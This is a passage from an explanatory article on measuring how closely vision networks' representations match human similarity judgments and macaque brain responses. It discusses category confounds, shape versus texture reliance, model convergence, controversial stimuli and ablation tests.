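| Numerical summary of overall shape | 0.16 | 0.63 |

For the sketches, four category labels predicted the human points better than any network did. A regression on labels predicts the center of each category, so the score of 0.91 means that 91% of the spread in the human points comes from differences between the four centers. A network that separates birds, dogs, cars and chairs can therefore score very well however it arranges the sketches within each category. Adding any of the networks to the labels and the other measures explained at most a further 1% of the variance.

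The labels are much worse at predicting actual choices. They predict a choice only when exactly one of the two options belongs to the same category as the reference drawing, which isn't the case in more than 62% of triplets. A configuration can therefore have a small M² and still predict most of the judgments that produced it poorly.

The labels explain none of the variation within a category. The blurred images have the best average fit there, 0.50, even though they were almost useless across the whole set. The average fit was 0.34 for fine detail, 0.28 for parts and 0.23 for overall shape. Mukherjee and Rogers report all four as significant, but the last two are weak, because a regression with seven predictors and 32 sketches would give a fit of about 0.23 by chance.

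The results for the abstract shapes favor the networks more. The shapes had no names, so people had to judge them by form, and adding a network to the simpler measures explained between 11% and 29% more of the variance along each human dimension. However, the shapes, which Schmidt and Fleming devised in 2016, were variations on four base forms, and Mukherjee and Rogers didn't test labels for those four families. Some of the networks' advantage may again come from sorting drawings into groups.

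### Predicting the network from the brain

Most comparisons of networks with brains test whether the network's features can predict the responses of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also tested whether neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques can predict the network's features. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against varied backgrounds, and another 300 showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026).

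Networks that did well in the usual direction, predicting neurons from network units, explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses. In the other direction, many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. This might happen because the recordings sampled few neurons and missed the relevant ones. To check this, Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's and found no such asymmetry, so the mismatch seems to come from the networks rather than the recordings.

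Procrustes distance counts irrelevant network features as error, whereas ordinary regression can hide this kind of mismatch. If a share u of the network's squared spread is uncorrelated with every human dimension, the rest can contribute a fit of at most 1 − u, so M² is at least u. A small M² for a complete layer therefore rules out a large amount of unshared variation over the tested objects. This no longer holds if researchers select features or reduce the layer to a few components.

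Muzellec and Kar call the units that neurons predict well "common" and the rest "unique". The follow-up study *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) corrects the prediction scores for unreliable responses, then labels the top 20% of units common and the bottom 20% unique. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), the best-predicted units were also better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how accurately people and macaques tell objects apart. This is useful evidence because the researchers used neurons to choose the units and behavior to test them.

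The same analysis would need more care with similarity judgments. Eight dimensions derived from these judgments can't predict thousands of varied network features, and they couldn't predict the responses of all the neurons in a person's visual system either. Low scores would show that the network contains a lot of information that people don't use to judge similarity, but the human brain might contain that information too.

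### Shape, texture and what networks share

Everyday photographs rarely separate an object's outline from its texture. Biyu J. He's team at New York University did separate them in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, which Voss (2026) describes in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*. The team altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of pictures of things such as cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob, then tested people and more than 200 networks on the altered pictures. When only overall shape could identify the object, every kind of network did worse than people.

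*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that people rely heavily on shape when they classify objects, while networks rely more on texture. Its 120,000 images show objects from many viewpoints with their textures replaced.

Both studies measured recognition, so neither gives a value of M², but they make the covariation objection more plausible. In ordinary photographs, a cup has both the shape and the surface of a cup, so a network that relied on surfaces could reproduce much of a geometry that people derive from shapes.

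The reason the networks fall short is less clear. More than 200 were tested, so the cause is not a peculiarity of one design, but networks trained on similar photographs may share tendencies from their training. According to Voss, the leading hypothesis is that using texture improves performance on large photographic datasets. The weakness may not be permanent. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose an account of how deep vision models process objects as wholes.

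Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found a more favorable result in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They compared 162 models, 99 of them convolutional, on 22,248 photographs of the 1,854 THINGS objects. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of pictures and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions with no negative values, much like the SPoSE dimensions of human judgments. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

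The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical score of 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same model. Widely shared dimensions often stood for things like animals or food. People found only 4% of the most shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 78% of the least shared. Neither a model's size nor its classification accuracy predicted how many of its dimensions other models shared.

Mahner and colleagues divided each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half and used each half to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The more shared half was right 42% of the time and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more shared half also better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex. This suggests that the models' agreement with people comes partly from dimensions that many kinds of training produce.

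However, the effect is small. Disagreement among people limits accuracy on these judgments to about 68%, and the more shared half of the dimensions closes only a quarter of the gap between guessing and that limit. The less shared dimensions contribute just as much to each model's similarities, so they also affect M² for the whole layer. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete".

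Their analysis only partly answers the category objection. Models with more shared dimensions still predicted people better after the researchers controlled for how strongly each model grouped pictures of the same object. But that control concerns 1,854 narrow categories, such as cups or hammers, so it doesn't remove the advantage of separating animals from tools, the kind of distinction that predicted similarity judgments so well in Jozwik and colleagues' study.

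Agreement among networks isn't by itself evidence about people. The networks in the New York study, for example, shared a weakness that people don't have. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) treats convergence as the default and asks where representations diverge, which is also a sensible approach to a low M².

### Pictures on which the models disagree

The most direct reply to the covariation objection is to choose pictures that break the covariation. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on varied sets and on "controversial stimuli", pictures for which rival models make different predictions. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains that researchers cannot choose between models that perform equally well. His group and others therefore use AI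 to create images for which the models' predictions differ, then show them to people or animals.

Researchers could search for a set of pictures on which the M² between two networks is large, then collect human judgments of that set. The test is guaranteed to be informative because the angle θ from the earlier discussion of metrics obeys the triangle inequality. If the two networks are 60 degrees apart, people must be at least 30 degrees from one of them. In terms of M², networks that are 0.75 apart can't both be closer than 0.25 to people. With ordinary photographs, the networks might be only 0.05 apart, and noise in the judgments could easily hide which network matched people better.

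Work on neurons shows how much the choice of images can matter. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used the models to create images intended to control how strongly neurons fired, then recorded neurons in monkeys viewing those images.

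A network might fail on an artificial image, such as a cup with the texture of a cat, because it has never seen anything like it, while handling real cups much as people do. Simple changes, such as photographing the same objects on different tables, are less dramatic but easier to interpret, so it is best to use both.

### Behavior and interventions

Another reply is to predict a different kind of behavior. The rock configurations, for instance, predicted both how people rate the similarity of rocks and how they classify them. Success on a second task makes it less likely that the match depends on how people use a rating scale, but it can't rule out a confound if both tasks use the same photographs. If each kind of rock has its own background, a network that relies on the background could predict both ratings and categories. The second task therefore needs new pictures, preferably ones in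 which the rival properties don't vary together.

Prediction alone also doesn't show how a system processes information. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that researchers have to measure and manipulate a system's component processes to learn which relationships persist when something changes. In a network, they can do this by switching features off.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* describes an experiment on network units that, like some regions of the human brain, respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. The researchers tried to predict the brain regions' responses without those units, and then with only those units. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for this prediction. A unit with preferences similar to a brain region's may therefore contribute little to the network's ability to predict that region's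 responses.

Features that a search selects for their fit to human similarity need the same treatment. Suppose the selected features seem to respond to handles:

1. Switch the features off, let the change pass through to the later layers, and record how the network's choices change on held-out pictures.
2. Do the same with random sets of features that have the same size and spread.
3. Edit the pictures to remove the handles, leaving everything else as similar as possible.
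4. Collect new judgments from people, and test whether the cups move in the human configuration as they do in the network's.

Switching features off shows which ones the network uses, and editing the pictures shows whether people rely on the same properties. If an edit changes the network's choices but not people's similarity judgments, the selected features matched those judgments through some property other than the one edited. If switching the features off has no effect, they may be irrelevant, or other features may duplicate them. Switching off the duplicates at the same time would help distinguish these explanations. The results may also differ between object categories, since searches on different categories select different features.

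Even a successful experiment of this kind shows only that a property matters to both systems, which could still use different processing steps to extract it. Comparing response times, errors on briefly shown pictures, and the order in which information becomes available, none of which M² measures, would narrow the possibilities further.

### What a poor match leaves open

Dujmović and colleagues argue that RSA is better for rejecting models than for selecting them, because a correct model must reproduce the similarity structure. The same reasoning applies to M², but a large distance is grounds for rejecting only the combination of a particular layer and particular weights as an account of a particular set of judgments. The layer, the weights or the judgments could be at fault.

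A large M² can't show that a network is missing information, because the network may have all the right features but weight them differently than people do. If people weight eight dimensions equally and a network has exactly those dimensions but makes one far stronger than the others, M² can approach 0.875, even though reweighting the dimensions would remove the mismatch.

In Mukherjee and Rogers' study of abstract shapes, the transformer trained with captions predicted the human points best after regression, with a fit of 0.79. But it did worst of the five networks when the researchers used the networks' original distances to predict people's choices. They suggest that its features contain a lot of information that people ignore when comparing shapes.

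A poor match can also come from the human data. People may have judged objects by use or meaning when the researchers were interested in appearance, a few unusual ratings may have distorted the MDS, or the average may hide differences between groups of people. Before attributing the mismatch to the network, researchers can test these explanations by comparing M² with the noise ceiling, repeating the study with clearer instructions, and fitting each group separately.

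A poor match does not imply that two systems behave differently. They can arrange the members of each category very differently and still name every object correctly. A large M² would then reflect a real difference in geometry, but the difference would matter only for tasks that depend on distances within categories.
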